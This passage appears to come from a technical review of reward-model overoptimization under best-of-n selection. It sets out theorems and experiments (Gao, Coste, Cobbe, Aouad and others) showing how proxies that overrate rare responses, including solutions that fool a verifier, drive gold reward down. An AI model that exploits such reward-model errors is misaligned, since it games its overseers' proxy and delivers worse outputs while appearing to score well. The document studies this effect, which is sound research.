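Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 responses from the reference policy have standard normal gold reward, and that the proxy scores them exactly right. The remaining response has low gold reward, but the proxy gives it a score of 6, which an ordinary response exceeds about once in a billion draws.

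Best-of-n returns an ordinary response only if all n candidates are ordinary, which has probability 0.999^n. In that case it returns the candidate with the highest gold reward; otherwise it returns a trap. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the average gold rewards below, for traps with a gold reward of 0 (as good as an average response) and for traps with a gold reward of −2.

| n | Chance of returning a trap | Proxy reward | Gold reward, traps worth 0 | Gold reward, traps worth −2 |
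|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 6.00 | about 0 | −2.00 |

With traps worth 0, gold reward peaks at about 2.28 near n = 130 and then falls to the average for an unselected response. With traps worth −2, best-of-10,000 does far worse than the first response the policy writes. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, even though the candidates at n = 10,000 come from the same distribution as the single candidate at n = 1.

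This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, pairwise accuracy. It ranks 99.9 percent of random pairs correctly when traps are worth 0 and 99.8 percent when they are worth −2, because it can misrank a pair only if the pair contains a trap, and about one pair in 500 does. By comparison, the human judges in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only about three comparisons in four.

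Training might remove such an error, since a large training set would contain many of these traps, but rarer traps are harder to learn and lower gold reward at larger n. If one response in 60,000 is a trap worth 0, gold reward peaks at about 3.4 near n = 4,300 and falls to about 1.6 at n = 60,000. In both cases the fall begins when n is only around a tenth of the number of responses per trap, because by then extra draws add little to the best ordinary candidate.

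### Why independent error cannot push gold reward below average

Traps worth 0 brought gold reward back down to the reference policy's average, whereas traps worth −2 took it below that average. This is because best-of-n can do worse on average than a single draw only if the error depends on gold reward, whatever the error's distribution.

The proof needs only one fact about best-of-n, which is that the factor by which it multiplies a response's probability never decreases as the proxy score rises. Call this factor the weight. Fix some amount of error, and consider two responses to the same prompt that both carry exactly that error, with gold rewards a and b. The response with the higher gold reward also has the higher proxy reward, so its weight is at least as large. The product

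(a − b) × (weight of a − weight of b)

is therefore never negative. Now draw a and b independently from the responses that carry this error, and average the product over all such draws. Expanding it gives twice the difference between two quantities, the average of gold reward times weight and the average gold reward times the average weight. Since the product is never negative, neither is this difference.

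The last step is the first to use independence, which guarantees that responses with this amount of error have the same average gold reward as all responses. Since the weights average 1 under the reference policy, averaging over every possible amount of error shows that the returned response's expected gold reward is at least the reference policy's average. The argument requires that average to be finite, but assumes nothing else about the tails.

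The last step also shows that gold reward can fall below average only if responses with large positive error are worse than average. A trap with a gold reward of −2 and a score of 6 has an error of 8, and every response with that error has a gold reward of −2. If the trap's gold reward is 0 instead, its error is 6, and responses with that error are exactly average, so gold reward does not fall below average.

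### Heavy tails and the return to average

Independent error can still make gold reward fall, though not as far as that floor. Heavy-tailed error is the clearest example. With log-concave error, by contrast, the likelihood ratio for a gold reward of 3 over a gold reward of 1 never falls as the proxy reward rises.

Suppose instead that the density of the error shrinks like 1/x⁴ for large x. The ratio is then about 2.7 at a proxy reward of 10, 1.6 at 20 and 1.1 at 100. A very high score is hardly more probable for a good response than for a mediocre one, because nearly all of such a score is almost certainly error. If gold reward is standard normal, the expected gold reward is about 0.2 for a response with a proxy reward of 20 and about 0.04 for one with a proxy reward of 100. As n increases, gold reward rises at first, while the winning scores are still ordinary, and then falls back toward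 the average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They show that, conditional on proxy reward exceeding a threshold, expected gold reward converges to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises without limit. Besides independence, they assume that gold reward has a finite average, that the error is subexponential, and that the tail of gold reward is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor of the threshold. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two draws is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it.

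Their companion theorem covers light tails. If the error is independent and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and if gold reward has a finite average but no upper limit, then expected gold reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Both theorems are about thresholds, but they also apply to best-of-n. Given the second-best candidate's score, the winner is a random response from among those that score higher. The second-best score therefore acts as a threshold, which rises as n grows.

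These results describe the limit, and gold reward can still fall along the way. The independent error from the previous section, which adds 10 points to one response in a hundred, has a light tail, so gold reward must eventually grow without limit. Yet with standard normal gold reward, best-of-n reaches about 1.5 at n = 25, drops to about 0.8 at n = 200, and returns to about 1.5 by n = 1,000. At n = 200, the candidates typically include one or two responses with the extra 10 points, and one of these is selected whatever its quality. By n = 1,000 there are about ten, and the best of them, which is selected, is a good response. Gold reward changes direction twice in this example, so it cannot meet the regularity conditions under which Khalaf and colleagues proved that there is at most one such change.

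### What heavy tails do to a KL penalty

The other results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern policies trained with a KL penalty. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

The construction takes all responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now score above t. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses increased. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

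For example, let the probability of a score above t be 1/t³. Responses that score above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in a thousand increases the average score by 15 and adds about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could increase the average by at most 0.2.

Kwa and colleagues show that this also holds for language models, which generate text one token at a time and are scored only on the finished text. They also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the KL divergence is small. If gold reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and practically no improvement in gold reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it can occur even when the errors are not independent of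 gold reward.

This result has little bearing on best-of-n, because the policy in the example makes some responses a billion times more likely, which best-of-n cannot do with fewer than a billion samples. Kwa and colleagues also describe policies like this as one family of high scorers, not the single optimum, and they think training would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow.

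However, they prove that if gold reward and error are both light-tailed and independent, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the gold reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. The best policy exponentially tilts the distribution of proxy reward. Because proxy reward is the sum of gold reward and error, the tilt splits into a separate weight for each, and the error has no effect on the distribution of gold reward. As long as the reweighted distribution exists, a weaker penalty always means a higher average gold reward.

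Best-of-n lacks this property because its weights depend on rank. With the 10-point error above, gold reward rises steadily under the ideal KL-penalized policy as the penalty shrinks, but dips under best-of-n. Gold reward can therefore fall under one procedure and not another, even when both use the same proxy to reweight responses from the same unchanged policy.

### Error that depends on quality

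Gold reward can fall below average only if the proxy's error depends on gold reward, and this dependence can be subtle. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of gold reward. Gold reward is standard normal. The proxy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. High proxy rewards then come mostly from responses in the noisy range, because a noise draw of 5 is much more common than a gold reward of 5. By direct calculation, expected gold reward is about 0.9 at a proxy reward of 2 and about 0.3 at a proxy reward of 4.

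They give the limit at extreme scores as 0, but it should be 1. Responses at the top edge of the noisy band reach a given high score most easily, so at extreme scores the responses concentrate near a gold reward of 1. Their point still holds, because gold reward levels off here, whereas it would grow without limit if the noise were independent and light-tailed.

Gold reward falls below average if the noisy band in the example runs from −2 to −1 instead. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from responses with a gold reward near −1, while the reference policy averages 0. The noise is still normal and still averages zero at every level of quality. Only the set of responses that the proxy scores erratically has changed. A reward model that judges good answers consistently and bad ones erratically has this problem. Yano and colleagues model a similar case, in which incorrect answers have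 more variable scores than correct ones.

Ben-Haim's argument for a guaranteed gap between proxy and gold reward also assumes that the proxy is unbiased at each quality level. Under that assumption, gold reward can evidently rise steadily, collapse, or do anything in between.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. They examined the shape of the score distributions with probability plots and the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a tail decays.

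Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. An automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores found little. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

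They conclude that the reward models appear light-tailed. This evidence has limits for best-of-n. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in 100,000 responses. They also measured the proxy reward, not the error, although they expect light-tailed scores to imply light-tailed errors except in unusual cases. More importantly, traps can make gold reward collapse even when the tail is light. This happens in the example with one trap in a thousand, where no score is much above 6.

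From their measurements, they infer that the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed came from dependence between error and quality. Alternatively, they suggest that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error where the open ones did not. For best-of-n, the fall could also come from an independent, light-tailed error that isn't log-concave, like the 10-point error. Such an error could explain a fall over a range of n, but not a fall below the reference policy's average.

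*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) computed Hill estimates separately for each of 500 prompts, from 1,024 responses per prompt, and the results ranged from light to heavy. These results neither confirm nor refute the earlier light-tail finding, because the paper measured proxy scores rather than errors and uses "heavy" in a different sense. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. By the definition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, every score with an upper limit is light-tailed. *Best-of-Tails* does show that the shape of the upper tail varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, which a distribution pooled over many texts would hide.

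### A worst-case bound from the average squared error

Another line of theory examines how bad the result can get for a given average size of the error under the reference policy, without assuming anything about the error's shape or its relation to quality.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the error on a prompt by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and gold reward over responses from the reference policy. They use ε² to bound the error of the responses that best-of-n returns. The average absolute error of the returned responses equals the average, over reference responses, of the absolute error times the density ratio of best-of-n to the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the average squared error and the average squared density ratio. The average squared error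 is ε², and the average squared density ratio is at most n because the ratio never exceeds n and averages 1. The average absolute error of the returned responses is therefore at most √(n·ε²).

For continuous scores, the average square of the density ratio is about n/2, which tightens the bound by a factor of about 1.4. In the trap example with traps worth 0, ε² is 0.001 × 36 = 0.036. At n = 1,000, the tighter bound allows a proxy–gold gap of 4.2, and the actual gap is 3.8. A single trap with probability about 1/n therefore produces a gap close to the largest possible for any proxy with this ε² at that n.

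The theorem itself concerns regret, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of some better benchmark policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

C × log(1/ε²) / n + √(n·ε²),

once n is large enough. C is the average density ratio of the benchmark policy's own responses relative to the reference policy, so it measures how rarely the reference policy writes what the benchmark writes. The term with C shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that the candidates include something as good as the benchmark's response. The term √(n·ε²) grows, because more draws also make it likelier that they include something the proxy badly overrates. With a typical error ε of 0.01, that term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1 at n = 10,000, where the bound no longer excludes anything.

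The best choice of n balances the two terms and leaves a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), which shrinks as the proxy improves. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n does better in the worst case, and that other ways of selecting a response can achieve a smaller regret, proportional to ε. Best-of-n is weaker because n controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors. The disadvantage disappears, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the benchmark's probability for every response is at most a moderate multiple of the reference policy's. This holds, for example, when answers are simply right or wrong and the reference policy is often right.

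They also show that for every n there are cases where best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²), so the term is not an artifact of the proof. One of their constructions has three possible responses. The ordinary one has a gold reward of 0. The good one has a gold reward of 1, which the proxy slightly underrates. The bad one has a proxy reward of 1, the highest of the three, but its gold reward is 1 − √(n·ε²), or 0 if that is negative. The reference policy generates the bad response with probability 1/(2n), so the n candidates include it about 39 percent of the time, and whenever they do, best-of-n returns it.

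This is the trap example in another form, and the candidates' distribution is fixed by construction. The probability of the bad response depends on n, so the theorem's lower bound uses a different worst case for each n. It does not show that regret grows like √n forever for a single reward model. For any fixed trap, the damage levels off once best-of-n returns the trap almost every time. In the example with one trap in a thousand, this happens by n = 10,000.

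### A bound on win rate

Sriraman and Block object to both quantities in this analysis. Multiplying every proxy score by 10 changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects. If people only compare responses, it is unclear whether gold reward has meaningful numerical values. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the proxy by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that it ranks differently from the gold reward. A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half an error. They measure the result by its win rate against fresh responses from the reference policy, where the gold ranking decides each comparison.

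Because the density ratio never exceeds n, a pair of one returned and one fresh response is at most n times as likely to be misranked as a pair of ordinary responses. The win rates by gold and proxy reward therefore differ by at most n times the pairwise error. In the example with traps worth 0, the pairwise error is 0.001, so at n = 100 the bound is 0.10. The actual difference is about 0.05.

The full theorem limits the win-rate regret to a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is n × (pairwise error), multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The second is the part of the benchmark policy's probability that best-of-n could not reproduce, because the benchmark makes some responses likelier than n divided by the same logarithmic factor would allow. Sriraman and Block then prove that every selection method has cases where its regret matches this sum at the best n, apart from the logarithm.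 They conclude that, on this measure, no method beats well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

Their hard cases, unlike traps, use a rare set of responses that are better than the proxy indicates. The benchmark policy returns these responses often and the selection method seldom does, so the selection method misses gains that the benchmark gets, but its gold reward need not fall at any n. They acknowledge that the win rate of best-of-n can also fall. In the example with traps worth 0, it peaks at about 96 percent near n = 45 and drops to 50 percent by n = 10,000. The optimality result applies only when n is near the peak, and choosing such an n requires knowing the pairwise error.

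The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-n mainly because win rate ignores the size of reward differences. The constructions that make best-of-n fail on expected reward rely on rare responses with large differences in reward, and Sriraman and Block point out that these barely change the win rate. If the traps in the example were worth −100, the proxy would still rank 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, and best-of-100 would still win about 90 percent of its comparisons. But its average gold reward would be about −7.3, compared with roughly zero for a single draw. Win rate is a reasonable measure when a trap is a slightly clumsy summary, but a 90 percent win rate is not reassuring when a trap is dangerous medical advice.

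### Reading the bounds for real reward models

An upper bound of this kind guarantees that gold reward is close to the proxy's estimate, wherever the errors lie, if the average error under the reference policy is small enough for the given n. This condition is very hard to meet. A reward model that misranks 20 percent of pairs, which would be good by current standards, has n × (pairwise error) = 1 at n = 5, so the bound gives no guarantee on win rate for n of 5 or more.

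An empty guarantee does not show that gold reward falls. For n = 1,000, the table contrasts the trap proxy with the normal-noise proxy from the previous section, in which gold reward and error both have variance 1.

| | Normal noise | Traps worth 0, one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs misranked | 25% | 0.1% |
| Average squared error ε² | 1 | 0.036 |
| Largest gap the squared-error bound allows | 22.4 | 4.2 |
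| Actual gap | 2.29 | 3.79 |
| Gold reward of the returned response | 2.29, still rising | 1.19, falling |

The proxy that makes 250 times as many ranking mistakes gives the better result. Its mistakes are spread across the whole range of scores and matter less as the top candidates get better. The trap proxy makes almost no mistakes, but all of them are at the very top of the range, where best-of-n selects. Neither average shows where the mistakes are, so pairwise accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of the n at which gold reward will start to fall.

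The lower bounds prove that some proxies with small average error cause best-of-n to select badly, even when the policy is fixed and the candidates come from the distribution on which the error was measured. Selection on in-distribution errors is therefore enough, in principle, to make gold reward fall. An argument over all possible error functions cannot show whether training neural networks tends to produce such proxies.

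Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be too pessimistic. As an illustration, they plotted the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers to a single grade-school math problem. The most accurate of the four gave its highest score to a correct answer. With that model, a large enough n always selects a correct answer to this problem, whatever the average error.

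## What best-of-n experiments with matched training data found

When the reference policy writes both the proxy's training responses and the best-of-n candidates, an experiment can show whether trained reward models make the rare, large errors that cause gold reward to fall. Any fall in gold reward then can't be due to policy drift or to training responses from another source. At least four experiments come close to this design.

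Gao et al. and Aouad et al. test many values of n without drawing new samples for each. They draw one large pool of responses per prompt, then calculate the average result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n responses. If the pool contains S responses, the one the proxy ranks r-th from the bottom is the top response in a random subset with probability C(r−1, n−1) / C(S, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is unbiased, but it depends increasingly on the few top-ranked responses as n approaches S. The pool's top response has half the weight at n = S/2 and all of it at n = S. With 128 test prompts, as in the experiment by Aouad et al., the last point on each curve depends on only 128 responses, so a small fall there would be hard to distinguish from chance.

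### A rise and a fall, predicted in advance

Gao and colleagues generated the response pairs with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy fine-tuned on human-written answers. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs without random noise, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues do not report whether the best-of-n prompts also appeared in the training data.

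Averaged over prompts, gold reward rose with n and then fell. The formula they fitted, d(α − βd), is a parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Its slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to the reference policy's average at d = α/β, twice as far out. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

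The parabola looks lopsided when plotted against n because d grows slowly with n. Suppose gold reward peaks at n = 100, where d is 1.90. The formula then gives 92 percent of the peak value at n = 1,000, 56 percent at n = 60,000, and zero at about n = 5 million. For the same reason, changes in the coefficients can greatly shift the n at which gold reward peaks. Halving β doubles both the peak gold reward and the d at which it occurs, which in this example moves the peak from n = 100 to about n = 5 million.

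Gao and colleagues report that the curve fitted to data up to n = 1,000 accurately predicted the gold rewards they later measured up to n = 60,000. An advance prediction is better evidence than a fit made after the fact, but this test was less demanding than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d grew by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. The extrapolated fits systematically underestimated proxy rewards, so the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew faster than predicted.

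The parabola keeps falling beyond the measured range, and Gao and colleagues mention an unbounded loss in the limit. Gold reward under best-of-n with a fixed proxy need not fall forever, since it levels off in the trap example. The curve's smooth shape also doesn't identify the cause of the fall. If prompts have traps of very different rarity, gold reward drops at a different n for each prompt, and the average declines smoothly. The average would also decline smoothly if the proxy gradually became less accurate toward the top of its range.

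### Better proxies and cleaner labels

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. They found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and that gold reward peaked at a smaller n for smaller proxies. Distance from the reference policy therefore can't be the whole cause of the fall in gold reward, because the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. Policy size mattered much less than proxy size. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

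More training data also helped. Proxies of every size were barely better than guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and then improved steadily. New comparisons helped more than extra passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially higher gold reward.

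Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. Validation loss could miss errors at the very top of the ranking, as pairwise accuracy does in the trap example, but this weak evidence suggests that in these reward models those errors tend to shrink as validation loss falls.

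In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated this design with open models and tested the effect of wrong labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. In a second version of the dataset, 25 percent of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. On each version they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed, and one selection rule averaged the five scores. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats.

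Selecting by the average score produced overoptimization with noisy labels but not with clean ones. The same policy wrote the responses and the same gold model scored them in both cases, so this difference can't be due to a change in where the candidates came from. The wrong labels made the proxies worse, and that was enough to cause overoptimization.

Label noise plausibly does the most damage among the kinds of responses that best-of-n selects. If a kind of response appears in hundreds of comparisons and each label has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, the correct labels will almost certainly outnumber the wrong ones. If it appears in only three, there is a 16 percent chance that at least two labels are wrong. A proxy could then learn to overrate a rare kind of response that the gold model dislikes. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because it treats each kind of response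 separately, whereas a neural network shares information between similar responses.

Ensembles also show that some of the error does not come from the data. The five proxies for each dataset were trained on identical comparisons, yet selecting with all five gave a higher final gold reward than a single proxy did on average, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Errors that change with the random seed resemble independent noise more than systematic mistakes do. Averaging reduces them, but not the errors all five proxies share.

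### Math problems with checkable answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) came out a year before the scaling-law study and used no gold reward model. It tested models on grade-school math problems and counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, the generator, on about 7,500 training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in total, which were labeled by whether their final answers were right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labeled solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

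For each of about 1,000 new test problems, the generator wrote many solutions and the procedure returned the one with the highest verifier score. This is best-of-n with the verifier as the proxy and correctness as the gold reward. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to 400 and declined beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of a longer search.

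The verifier's training solutions and the test candidates came from the same generator, but their distributions did not match exactly. The generator had trained on the training problems and their written solutions, so it probably solved them more often than new problems and made different mistakes on them. Cobbe and colleagues limited this effect by training the generator for only two passes over the data, because more training made its solutions less varied. Still, the verifier may have seen too few of the mistakes the generator makes on unfamiliar problems.

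They also found that a large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. They suspected from this that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking a solution thoroughly. Such heuristics can separate typical correct solutions from typical incorrect ones and still fail on an incorrect solution that looks right.

They also let the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer. Letting the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. Voting therefore beat picking the single highest-scoring solution, but this is only indirect evidence about the verifier's errors, because voting also uses the number of solutions that reach the same answer, which the verifier's scores leave out.

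### How much gain the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues give an exact form to their limit on the gain that M comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, and knows about gold reward only through M comparisons, its average gain over the reference policy is at most

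σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL budget, K. By a standard inequality, for any positive number t, the gain multiplied by t is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (gold reward − mean)) under the reference policy. The reference policy does not use gold rewards to choose responses, so this logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t to √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound at σ√(2K). For best-of-8,192, K is about 8 nats and the limit is 4.0σ. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses by gold reward would gain about 3.8σ, so the limit is quite tight.

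The second limit comes from the data. The comparisons contain at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of them are suitable answers to the current prompt. No policy can do better than return the best of these. The highest of k normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean, which gives the second term.

A policy can come close to the combined limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, about 770 for M = 300,000, and so rank them completely. Picking the highest-ranked suitable response then gives a gain that depends on the logarithm of p√(2M) instead of 2pM. Taking the square root of a number halves its logarithm, so for large M this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2.

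This theory predicts that gold reward will plateau, but does not by itself predict that it will fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy reward of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparison data. The average gold reward of the selected responses then equals their average proxy reward, so optimizing harder can stop helping but cannot hurt on average. The same would be true of the math verifier if its scores were accurate probabilities for the solutions to each problem, because the highest-scoring solution would then always be the one most likely to be correct. Limited data alone therefore explains why gold reward stops rising. Gold reward falls only if the proxy scores some responses higher than its data justify, which trained neural networks can do.

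### Fits over a 500-fold range of data

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on the Qwen3 language models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A single reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated all the responses to 1,000 training prompts and 128 new test prompts. For each proxy, they found the n up to 8,192 with the highest average gold reward and recorded that peak.

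They then fitted the peaks of ten proxies, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with formulas of the form a + b × f(M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy size, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Returns to data therefore diminish steeply, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

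The results don't clearly show whether √(log M) or log M fits better. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the two fits did not differ significantly in any setting, though log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted better. The R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all settings, and the 97 to 99 percent in the paper's abstract covers only the clean labels. The fits were somewhat worse in the noisy setting, where 33.6 percent of the labels were flipped at random.

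Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with exponential tilting in place of best-of-n and got nearly identical fits. With clean labels, R² for tilting and best-of-n was 0.991 and 0.992 with the smallest proxies, 0.989 for both with the middle size, and 0.970 and 0.972 with the largest. Tilting only reweights sampled responses, so this was a second experiment without drift, not a test of reinforcement learning. The similar R² values show that the peaks grew with M in a similar way under both methods, but not that they were equally high.

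Peaks alone don't show whether gold reward falls afterward. Aouad and colleagues plot complete best-of-n curves for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but their text doesn't make clear whether gold reward falls or only flattens for small M. A curve that peaks at n = 8,192, the largest value tested, shows no decline. The paper therefore provides good evidence of how high gold reward can rise with a given amount of data, but little evidence of how far it falls after the peak.

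The experiments varied the number of comparisons and the number of prompts together. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxy trained on 600 comparisons had seen only two prompts and the one trained on 300,000 had seen 1,000. The peak therefore grows with M at least partly because proxies trained on more prompts are better at judging responses to new ones, so its growth doesn't isolate the effect of having more comparisons for each prompt.

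The responses to the test prompts did not appear in the training data, so the theoretical model, taken literally, predicts no gain on new prompts. The probability p is meant to represent generalization across prompts, but it does this by letting the same response suit several prompts, and neural networks don't generalize that way. The good fits therefore support the formula more than the explanation behind it.

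The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues chose without looking at the rewards, skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, so the distributions had longer tails of bad responses than of good ones. Best-of-n can gain less from such a distribution than from a normal one, because the best responses are closer to the average and an overrated response can be much worse than average.

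### The four experiments compared

| Experiment | Did the same policy write the training responses and the candidates? | Were the test prompts new? | Largest n | Gold standard | Gold reward as n grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | 60,000 | Reward model, 6 billion parameters | Rose, then fell |
| Coste and colleagues, clean labels, average of five proxies | Yes | The dataset has a separate validation split | 12,500 | Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Did not fall |
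| Coste and colleagues, 25% wrong labels, average of five proxies | Yes | The dataset has a separate validation split | 12,500 | Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Fell |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Yes, but the policy had trained on the training problems | Yes | 3,200 | Correct final answer | Rose up to n = 400, then fell |
| Aouad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 8,192 | Reward model, 70 billion parameters | Higher peaks with more data; the text doesn't settle whether it fell afterward |

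The table leaves out the results of Yu and colleagues, who used off-the-shelf reward models.

A fall in gold reward within the tested range is more informative than the absence of one. Where the conditions of the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues hold, gold reward changes direction at most once, so once it starts to fall it does not rise again. But a curve that has not fallen by n = 12,500 may still peak later. With clean labels and an average of five proxies, Coste and colleagues may have moved the peak beyond the range they could practically test, which already took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

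### A reward model as the gold standard

In three of the four experiments, the gold standard is a neural network trained on a finite set of human judgments. The responses that best-of-n returns at n = 60,000 are rare in the gold model's training data too, so it may also score them wrongly. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same responses, the experiment understates the fall in quality. If the gold model underrates unusual but good responses, the experiment overstates the fall.

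Gao and colleagues say their results might not transfer to human judges, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. Their gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they could plausibly share errors. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, although models from different developers may still learn similar biases from similar text.

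The math experiment doesn't depend on a gold reward model, because arithmetic answers can be checked directly. Cobbe and colleagues counted solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning as correct, both in training the verifier and in testing it. This could have taught the verifier to give flawed reasoning high scores, but it can't explain why fewer final answers were right when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions. This drop in accuracy is therefore the best evidence that the declines measured with gold reward models are not just errors in those models.

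### New prompts as a remaining difference

Testing on new prompts creates no shift in the distribution of prompt–response pairs if the training and test prompts are random draws from the same collection and the same policy answers all of them. The design used by Aouad and colleagues comes close to this. Both sets of prompts came from a public dataset of questions that users had asked chatbots, and their topics were similar, with coding making up 32.5 percent of the training prompts and 33.6 percent of the test prompts.

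But a small sample of prompts can represent the collection very poorly. A proxy trained on two prompts has learned almost nothing about the range of test questions, so nearly every test prompt is unfamiliar to it even though all the prompts come from one source. The math experiment also has a real shift, because the generator behaves differently on problems it was trained on than on new ones.

Testing each proxy on fresh responses to both its own training prompts and new prompts could separate the two effects. If gold reward fell at about the same n in both tests, unfamiliar prompts could not be the main cause, and the proxy would have to be misscoring rare responses to familiar prompts. If gold reward fell only on new prompts, the cause would be poor generalization across prompts. The dataset built by Aouad and colleagues would suit this test, since it has 600 labeled responses for each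 training prompt, but they report results only for new prompts.

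## The case that trained policies leave the region the reward model learned

Best-of-n can lower gold reward while the policy stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can move its output much further than best-of-n can at any practical n. According to the drift explanation, this extra distance causes most of the drop in gold reward.

### A feature that stops tracking quality

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with d(α − β log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, instead of the parabola they used for best-of-n. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where gold reward equals β times d. Gold reward falls back to the starting policy's average at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n. They doubt that the formula holds very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at d =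 0.

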